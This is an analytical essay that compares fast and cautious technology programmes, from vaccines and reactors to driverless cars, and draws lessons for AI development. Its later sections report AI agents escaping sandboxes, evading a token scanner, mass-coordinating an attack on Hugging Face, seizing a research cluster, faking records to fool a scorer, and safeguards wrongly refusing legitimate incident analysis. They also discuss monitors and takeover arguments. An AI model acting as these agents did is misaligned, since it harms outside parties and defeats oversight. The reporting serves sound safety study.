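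Vaccine developers still ran large trials. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,500 people and Moderna about 30,400, and half of each trial's participants received a placebo. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19, so the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases (1 − 8/162). The trials produced results quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast. The regulator insisted on a median of two months' safety follow-up after the last dose, despite resistance from the White House. Trials of two other vaccines were paused for days or weeks while investigators examined unexplained illnesses.

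Trials of this size usually miss very rare harms. If a vaccine seriously injures 1 person in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people has only an 18 percent chance of including any cases. Regulators therefore have to look for such injuries once millions of people have had the vaccine. In April 2021 they paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million recipients, and they later restricted its use. They also found that the messenger-RNA vaccines could cause heart inflammation, usually mild and mostly in young men.

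| Vaccine | Harm | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cutter polio vaccine, 1955 | About 200 people paralysed and 10 killed | 1 paralysed per 1,000 children vaccinated |
| Pfizer COVID-19, boys aged 16–17 | Heart inflammation after the second dose | 1 in 9,400 |
| Swine flu, 1976 | About 450 cases of paralysis, mostly temporary | 1 in 100,000 |
| Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 | 60 cases of clotting, 9 of them fatal | 1 in 300,000 |

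The polio vaccine had an even larger trial than the COVID-19 vaccines. In 1954 well over a million children took part in a test of Jonas Salk's vaccine, which contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. Researchers announced on 12 April 1955 that it worked, and the government licensed it the same day. Within two weeks, doctors were reporting paralysis in children who had received vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories of California. Some of its batches contained live virus. About 40,000 children developed mild polio, and some passed the virus to their families.

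The trial had used vaccine made by other companies under much tighter supervision. Three laboratories checked every batch before any child received it. After licensing, the government mostly relied on the manufacturers' own tests, which could miss small amounts of live virus. Cutter had found live virus in several batches and thrown them away, but it did not have to report them, so officials could not tell that its process was unreliable. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had also found live virus in Cutter's samples before the licence, but her superiors did not act. The government suspended the whole programme in May, tightened the tests and then restarted it. The vaccine went on to prevent far more paralysis than the accident had caused.

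In 1976 the United States rushed out a vaccine for a flu pandemic that never came. Early that year, a new strain of swine flu infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire country. The virus had not spread beyond the base by the time vaccinations began in October, but the government went ahead and vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. It stopped in December, when doctors noticed extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The campaign caused about 450 extra cases, or roughly one per 100,000 people vaccinated, and some were fatal.

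During a real pandemic, a vaccine with that risk could have been well worth using. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. The government could have made the doses, stored them and waited to see whether the virus spread. This would have kept nearly all the benefit of starting early, though distributing the doses after an outbreak would have taken some weeks.

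A bad vaccine can hurt people across a whole country, but not all at once, so the number harmed depends on how many people receive it before someone notices the problem. Cutter's vaccine was very dangerous, and officials withdrew it after 15 days. The swine flu vaccine was much safer per dose, but it caused more cases of paralysis because it reached over two hundred times as many people.

### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

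Speed alone doesn't explain which of these programmes went wrong. The Navy built its first submarine reactor in a few years, while the Army reactor's crew died during routine maintenance. The COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months, while Salk's polio vaccine took years of research and then went wrong in a fortnight. Four programmes are too few to prove a general rule, but some differences between them are clear.

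The successful managers mostly risked money. They built factories they might not need, paid for rival designs and started on a submarine before its engine had run. If a gamble failed, the government lost some money but had something else to try. In the bad cases, someone had removed or ignored a check on the exact thing that failed. The government relaxed batch testing for polio vaccine, and some batches turned out to be faulty. NASA treated a spacecraft full of pure oxygen as safe because the rocket had no fuel. Working in parallel did not require either decision.

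People also responded differently to bad news. Rickover replaced the pipes on a submarine that was nearly due to sail, and regulators paused a vaccine during a pandemic after six cases of blood clots. The SL-1 operators kept running the reactor even though its control rods stuck, and the officials of 1976 continued vaccinating after months without a new outbreak. Stopping was easier for NASA, which had nearly three years left before its deadline when the fire happened, and for the vaccine regulators, who had other vaccines to offer.

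Almost all of these corrections came after a failure. Learning this way was possible because the failures were local or slow enough to stop. A safer hatch followed a fatal fire, and remote handling of plutonium followed two deaths. Igniting the atmosphere would have allowed no second attempt, so the bomb's designers had to determine before the first test whether it could happen. They could do so because they understood the physics well enough to assume the worst about everything they had not measured and still find an enormous safety margin. For Castle Bravo, designers relied on a best estimate instead and left out a reaction that supplied much of the explosion's energy.

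## Slower paths: gene splicing, nuclear power, airliners and driverless cars

Geneticists, reactor builders, airlines and driverless-car companies have mostly worked without a deadline like the one for the Moon landing. Some chose to slow down, and regulators forced others to. Their histories give some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of taking more time.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from one species to the DNA of another, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a monkey virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that it might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in laboratories and that lives in human intestines. Berg could not be sure his staff were safe, so he put off the work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant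 DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists, who treated viruses as chemicals and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

Other researchers went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 they had given *E. coli* a working antibiotic-resistance gene. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the hazards. Many scientists objected to the moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed it.

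The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists had very little data on the risks. They decided that research should resume under strict rules, though some prominent members objected. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976.

The rules required both physical and biological containment, with stricter levels for experiments that looked more dangerous. Physical containment ranged from P1, which meant ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment meant using bacteria that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. At its middle level, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive in the environment.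 If a million escaped, there would be at most a 1 percent chance that any survived.

The rules also included a procedure for changing them. As researchers learned more about the modified organisms, NIH relaxed the requirements, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching some of them. Berg and Singer report that researchers did millions of experiments in those twenty years with no documented hazard to public health, and that scientists overwhelmingly believed the modified cells had never posed a risk.

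If that view is right, the precautions guarded against a disaster that would not have happened anyway, but they slowed research fairly little. The moratorium lasted seven months, though the strictest rules inconvenienced researchers for longer. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its materials to a British military laboratory with P4 facilities. A rival team working with the young company Genentech succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, which the rules did not restrict. Medicines from the new technique arrived later than people at Asilomar had hoped, but Berg and Singer put this down to the difficulty of the experiments. Openness about the risks probably also helped scientists avoid worse restrictions, since legislators proposed various legal controls in the 1970s but passed none at the national level.

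Biologists could pause their own gene-splicing research largely because NIH funded the vast majority of it and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. They were also already used to guidance from NIH committees. The people asking for the pause were leading practitioners who were giving up their own experiments, and they asked for a short delay that would end with a meeting.

Very little money depended on the outcome yet. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early experiment both alarmed scientists and attracted entrepreneurs, but Genentech opened only in 1976, after the moratorium was over. If a dozen such companies had existed in 1974, with investors to repay, scientists might have responded differently to Berg's letter. The moratorium also did not bind armed forces. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union started a secret programme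 that later used genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs, and Western biologists did not learn of it for years. AI companies today have large revenues, many sources of funds and military customers, so Asilomar is a poor guide to whether they could stop.

### Civil nuclear power

Nuclear power slowed down far more than genetics did, and its builders did not choose to slow down. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and about half of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The US regulator stopped issuing licences for about a year, then demanded changes to control rooms, equipment and operator training. Companies had to rebuild parts of unfinished plants while paying interest on their loans. US reactors completed in the early 1970s had typically taken five to seven years to build, while many completed in the late 1980s took more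 than ten.

The accident came too late to explain the whole slowdown. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered in the five years before it, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) found that costs outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering and supervision, made up more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Nobody has cleanly separated the supervision needed to satisfy safety rules from the supervision that resulted from poor management.

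France built quickly over the same period. After the oil crisis of 1973, its state utility began building about fifty reactors in little more than a decade, using a few standard designs. By 1990 these reactors produced roughly three quarters of the country's electricity. Fuel melted in older French reactors in 1969 and 1980, but no French reactor accident is known to have killed a member of the public through radiation. So it is hard to argue that safe reactors had to take ten years to build. But American plants did become more reliable after 1979. The average reactor shut down unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the end of the 1990s.

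Utilities that built fewer reactors burned more coal and gas. In *Electricity Generation and Health* (2007), Markandya and Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), with a plausible range of 6 to 98, and that gas killed about 3. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If a utility opens one ten years late and burns coal in the meantime, the delay causes about 2,000 deaths at the central estimate. If it burns gas, the delay causes a little over 200, and if its customers use less electricity instead, it may cause none.

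In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen used similar death rates to calculate that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. Benjamin Sovacool and six colleagues disputed this in a published comment, arguing that without reactors, governments would not necessarily have burned coal and could have put the money into efficiency and renewable energy. Their objection is fair for a calculation about the next forty years but weaker for the 1970s and 1980s, when solar power was extremely expensive and utilities that cancelled reactors often did turn to coal.

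Estimates of what faster construction would have saved are even less reliable. Peter Lang's *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017) estimates that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015 if reactors had kept getting cheaper and more numerous as they did until the late 1960s. Few industries sustain their first decade's progress for another forty years, so this figure is best read as an upper limit.

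Nuclear accidents have killed far fewer people, on most estimates. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and most predictions of the eventual cancer deaths lie between 4,000 and 60,000. The slowdown therefore probably caused more deaths than it prevented, perhaps many more, though this depends on how many accidents a larger and less regulated industry would have had. It caused so many because coal smoke, which nuclear power would have reduced, was already killing people. Bostrom makes the same argument about waiting for superintelligence, since people are already dying of disease and ageing. Nuclear power differs in that a country can still change its policy after even a severe reactor accident, and France and the United States could both learn the consequences of their policies from experience.

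### Airliners

Airlines carried passengers for decades while flying was still quite dangerous, and reduced the danger as they went. Worldwide, there were about six fatal accidents per million airline flights in 1970 and about 0.5 per million in 2019. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety*, calculated that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, halving about every ten years.

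Better engines, radar and training all contributed, and so did finding out why each plane crashed. In January 1954 a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them based on guesses about the cause, and resumed flights in March. Another Comet broke up two weeks later. This time, government engineers put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and pumped the pressure up and down to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal tore. Manufacturers everywhere could then design against that kind of metal fatigue.

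Investigators need to be free to criticize anyone, including the authority that approved the aircraft. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from the Department of Transportation in 1974 for this reason. The NTSB cannot write rules or fine anybody, and American courts may not use its conclusions about the cause of a crash in lawsuits for damages. These limits make it easier for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate. Under international rules, too, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

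The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a company in a hurry can get around a careful system. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus, and it decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down in response to a single sensor. The company had promised airlines that pilots who knew the older 737 would need no simulator training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

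In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. The Federal Aviation Administration warned pilots about the problem but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, even though the agency's own analysis estimated that, without a correction, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. The two crashes came in roughly half a million flights, or about four per million, close to the rate passengers faced in the early 1970s.

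Aviation's strict limit on the probability of catastrophic failures did not help, because Boeing had not classed an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds. Regulators had also delegated much of the checking of the aircraft to Boeing's own employees. Everyone involved had access to fifty years of safety knowledge, but commercial pressure to avoid new training kept people from applying it.

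### Driverless cars

Driverless-car companies in the United States have expanded at very different speeds, sometimes in the same cities. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Cruise, owned by General Motors, set up services in Phoenix and Austin in 90 days in 2022 and wanted to be in ten cities by the end of 2023, according to *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025).

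On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise driverless car. The car braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise failed to tell regulators about the dragging, and California suspended its driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise stopped all its services within weeks. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that a law firm hired by the company found no intention to deceive, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. General Motors later absorbed what was left of Cruise.

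Uber had done worse in March 2018, when one of its test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture".

Waymo has by far the best documented record. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By its own analysis, they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 180 instead of about 1,020), and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

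Waymo makes substantial adjustments to the human crash rate before comparing it with its own. It raises the human rate because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes, and it gives extra weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These adjustments are reasonable, and the result does not depend heavily on them. Even if the true human rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have had 64 percent fewer injury crashes. There is too little data for a firm comparison of deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per hundred million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three in the distance Waymo covered.

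The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, a period covering about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81 percent fewer that caused injury. Since then Waymo has driven more than four times as far in a year and a half, and the reduction in injury crashes in its own figures is still about the same. Waymo's slow start does not seem to have prevented very rapid growth afterwards.

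Nobody outside the companies can check whether Waymo's caution made its cars safer than Cruise's. The IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 89 involving Waymo cars, but only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Mileage is missing for newer services too. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, gives eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's driverless taxi service, which could be a good or a terrible record depending on how far the cars had driven. Cruise's collapse is better evidence of the importance of honesty with regulators than of the danger of expanding quickly, though a company in a hurry may well find it harder to be honest.

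Waymo also had trouble when it moved to faster roads. It began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing. In May 2026 it paused them nationwide because cars had driven into sections closed for construction, and it brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November three cars entered another closure, on a freeway south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later California barred Waymo from freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company again stopped freeway rides everywhere (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

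Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Its good record does not show whether the ban was too strict, because the human crash rates in its analysis leave out freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that the company keeps changing its software, so the cars may have driven rather differently two years ago. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, because the regulator could ban its cars from one kind of road and leave them on the others.

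Delaying driverless cars also leads to deaths, since about 40,000 people die on American roads each year. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modelled the effects of introducing driverless cars when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, compared with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In many of their scenarios, starting early saves hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades, because the cars keep improving and more people use them. The weak point in the case for starting early is public trust. Cruise closed after one pedestrian was injured, and cars only slightly safer than human drivers would cause many such incidents.

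### What analogies can prove

A single example can show that something is possible. Scientists once suspended promising research because they feared its dangers, and France built reactors quickly without a disaster. But a short list of successes gives only a very imprecise estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

Suppose each of n comparable programmes had the same chance p of catastrophe, and none of them had one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the value of p at which the record would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring, and treat anything higher as implausible. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

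n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", and the result is called a 95 percent upper bound.

| Programmes without a catastrophe | Rule of three (3/n) | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Thirty successes in a row are therefore still compatible with a risk of nearly 10 percent each time. That is an upper bound, and the true risk could be far lower, but the record alone cannot establish that. Airlines can demonstrate tiny risks because they fly tens of millions of times a year, whereas nobody could list 300 technologies that could transform society.

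The calculation also assumes that people would have recorded any catastrophe, which is false for human extinction. Suppose thirty past programmes had each carried a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. People would survive in only about 4 percent of such worlds, but historians in every surviving world would count thirty successes and no failures. Some philosophers infer that a record of survival is very weak evidence of low risk. Teruji Thomas, however, argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that it counts as evidence in the ordinary way. If he is right, the table's bounds also apply to extinction, but they are still high.

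A milder survivorship bias affects any list drawn up from memory. Apollo comes to mind more easily than the nuclear-powered bomber that the United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Nobody knows how safe that aircraft would have been in service. If developers tend to abandon their most dangerous projects, the programmes that reached the public will look safer than those that might start next.

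The bound also depends on which technologies we count. If we treat AI as one more general-purpose technology, like electricity or the railways, we can list perhaps thirty inventions since 1750, none of which ended civilisation, and the bound is about 10 percent. A list of only those inventions that could plausibly kill most of humanity might include nuclear weapons, engineered germs and perhaps one more. With three cases, the exact bound is 63 percent. Both lists are defensible, and people tend to pick the one that suits what they already believe about AI.

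## Learning from small failures before a large one

Flying became safe partly because airliners crashed one at a time and investigators could work out why. AI companies mostly hope to learn the same way, from failures too small to do lasting damage. This works only if small failures come before large ones, and if their lessons still apply to much more capable systems.

### Releasing AI step by step

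In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. At the time, the company pictured AGI as a single moment and thought it could only practise for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* instead describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in stages, however, and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025).

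The main argument for iterative deployment is that use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in 2020 and believes it could not otherwise have learned how people would abuse such models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives more recent examples from a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, its instructions were to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment where it ran, and posted the results to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token into two pieces and rejoined them later.

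OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. Because only some staff had access, the company could pause the model, write new tests based on the failures, add a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restore access.

Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. When ChatGPT appeared, schools could start rethinking homework without also having to cope with AI that does most office work.

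Robert Trager, a researcher in AI governance, told Fortune that gradual release works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. He was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would stay that similar. If AI progress speeds up while companies release models at the same intervals, each step becomes larger and the previous model is a poorer guide to the next. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned about AI risk, objected that gradual release can expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have fixed it. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive", and says it may have to keep some future systems in secure settings or limit them to trusted users.

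### A speed limit that adjusts

The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo formalize this reasoning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. People can learn more by using more of it or by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear. Scaling up cannot be undone, so using more of the technology risks locking in harm, while waiting delays any benefits.

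Suppose, with invented figures, that the two possibilities are equally likely. At full scale the technology is worth 10 points a year to society if it is beneficial and −30 if it is harmful, so an immediate full launch has an expected value of −10 a year. A trial at a tenth of that scale has an expected value of only −1. If the trial reveals the truth, society can expand a beneficial technology and leave a harmful one where it is. The expected value in later years is then

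0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5

But suppose the trial misses half of all harmful technologies because their harms appear only at full scale. A technology that passes then has a two-thirds chance of being beneficial, and expanding it has an expected value of about −3.3 a year, so society shouldn't expand it even after a clean trial. With these figures, expansion makes sense only if the trial detects more than two thirds of harmful technologies.

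Koh and Sanguanmoo study how to regulate a company that controls the technology, may know more about it than the regulator does, and is more willing to take risks because it keeps much of the gain but bears little of the harm. They propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows by then, and forbids the company to go further. The limit rises faster after good news and stays where it is after bad news.

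No other rule guarantees a better worst-case result than the speed limit, whatever the company knows. A company with private bad news may choose to go slower than the limit, and when even a risk-loving company prefers to hold back, society benefits too. The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. For example, a tax that discouraged the company from approaching the limit might make it stop too early, and the regulator would then want to drop the tax.

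The result depends on strong assumptions: there is one company with no rival, harm grows smoothly with scale, and the regulator can observe the scale and enforce the limit perfectly. Irreversibility fits a model that anyone can download, but a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. The best available guarantee may also be poor. If small-scale use reveals little about large-scale harm, the regulator can only keep the limit low for a long time.

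Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. In the June 2026 version, they judged that a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that the most important trial can happen only once. The discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak about their 2025 book, reproduces the fullest statement of their argument. It has five steps:

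1. At some point an AI system, or a group of them, will be able to take over the world if it tries.
2. If that system is misaligned, nobody will survive to correct the mistake, so developers must align it before it reaches that point.
3. Until then, developers can test only systems that have no realistic chance of taking over. Good behaviour without the opportunity is weak evidence of good behaviour with it.
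4. Developers can try to simulate the opportunity. But to know whether the simulation is convincing, and how the system will change as it becomes more capable, they need a theory of AI minds that nobody has been able to test in the real conditions.
5. Theories of complicated systems often fail the first time people apply them in new conditions. Engineers who do succeed at the first attempt understand their systems far better than anyone understands AI.

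Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers should not proceed. They compare the third step to making a colleague, Bob, dictator of a country after trying him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob has every reason to behave well during the trial, because the townspeople are watching and can still remove him.

*AGI Ruin* (2022) accepts that the problem has a solution. In it, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future, full of simple methods that work. Researchers built neural networks with a delicate component for decades before they adopted a much simpler one that worked better. Yudkowsky expects them to face the first critical try with similarly delicate methods.

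He also accepts that people can learn from experiments on weaker systems. Critics have often thought he denies this, and much of the discussion under his post *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) is about whether they misread him. His example there is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. France had learned a great deal from that war, but not enough. When the defence failed in 1940, the country fell and could not try again, whereas a city's police force can change its methods after a failure.

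Both sides agree that small failures offer some lessons, but they disagree about how much those lessons apply to a system that could take control.

### Would there be warnings?

Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replies that change will come in stages, not on a single day. Companies will give AI systems the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager, so developers will only have to generalise from one generation to the next. He thinks it very unlikely that a model secretly seeking power could hide this perfectly through all those stages while still making mistakes at everything else. He expects progressively larger failures, so if people lose control, they will have "had many shots and missed them all". He adds that if superintelligence requires a completely new method, it is probably further away, which leaves more time.

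Yudkowsky answers that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between failures people can learn from and failures that kill them. The lessons still have to hold after the last step, however small that step is. Another participant pointed out that crossing a boundary doesn't always matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But a misaligned AI, unlike the machine, would have a reason to behave differently once it could win.

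Carlsmith gives a more hopeful example in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). People landed on the Moon on the first attempt because they had practised in conditions that were similar enough but less dangerous. He also notes that developers might catch an AI trying to take over and learn from the failed attempt. For example, an AI with a 10 percent chance of success might still try if it expected a later model to replace it.

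How reassuring Barak's long series of models is depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a misaligned line of models passes through five generations before one could take over, and that each has an even chance of failing visibly. If those chances are independent, the probability of no warning is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all the models behave well for as long as they cannot win. The probability of no warning becomes

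0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03 ≈ 22 percent

and no number of extra generations would bring it below 20 percent.

A warning also helps only if developers address its cause. One participant worried that companies will treat a falling rate of bad behaviour as progress even though the remaining cases are the ones that matter. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that even if nobody can solve alignment, developers can set up ways to catch and fix a misaligned model. This works only if the model misbehaves, or shows some other sign of misalignment, while people can still correct it.

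### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another.

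The agents found ways around both restrictions. METR and the research group Redwood sent three people to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and some private data. Over the following week, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

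Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer, although early news reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but the published paper on ExploitGym led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not improve their scores.

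Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among these. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined in anyway. Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. One hesitated over running unauthorised code, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, and some interfered with the transfer of private data.

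About 7 percent of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These were small tests aimed at the automated scorer. The investigators could not rule out having missed larger deceptions, because they had only six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable.

### Missed signs and lessons

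Smaller failures preceded the attack. An agent left its first message for others on 12 May, during training, and by late May an OpenAI team had seen both the messages and forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity crashed the system they were using to communicate. Security staff blocked one route, rebuilt the system and let the tests resume, but the leaders of that response did not know what the other team had seen. The agents had a new message board running by 8 July. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had also been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

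This is close to what Barak predicted, including the missed warnings. The failures grew over two months, and the company had a chance to stop them well before they affected anyone outside it.

The attack also shows a gap in the case for iterative deployment. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so even carefully staged public launches would not have prevented the harm. For the same reason, a speed limit would have to cover training and internal testing as well as deployment.

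OpenAI learned a lot after the breach. It found that training had rewarded agents for cheating, including by probing the systems around them, and that the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. It had already built monitors that read a model's reasoning, but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In a later test, the models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software.

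OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is broken. It paused one stage of training for its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

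When Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to help analyse the attack, it found that their safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking and blocked it, so it instead used a Chinese model that anyone can download. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that Altman called the attack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and said companies might have to pace AI development. Amodei later used the attack in his own argument for pacing. Alexander found Altman's surprise odd, since people who worry about AI risk had expected something like it for years.

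### A warning or a contained fault

Several security experts thought talk of rogue AI was misleading. "It's not gone rogue," Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He thought the system had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley of Loughborough University compared the incident to asking a dog to fetch a ball with the garden gate open. On this reading, the problems were a badly designed test and weak isolation, both of which engineers know how to fix.

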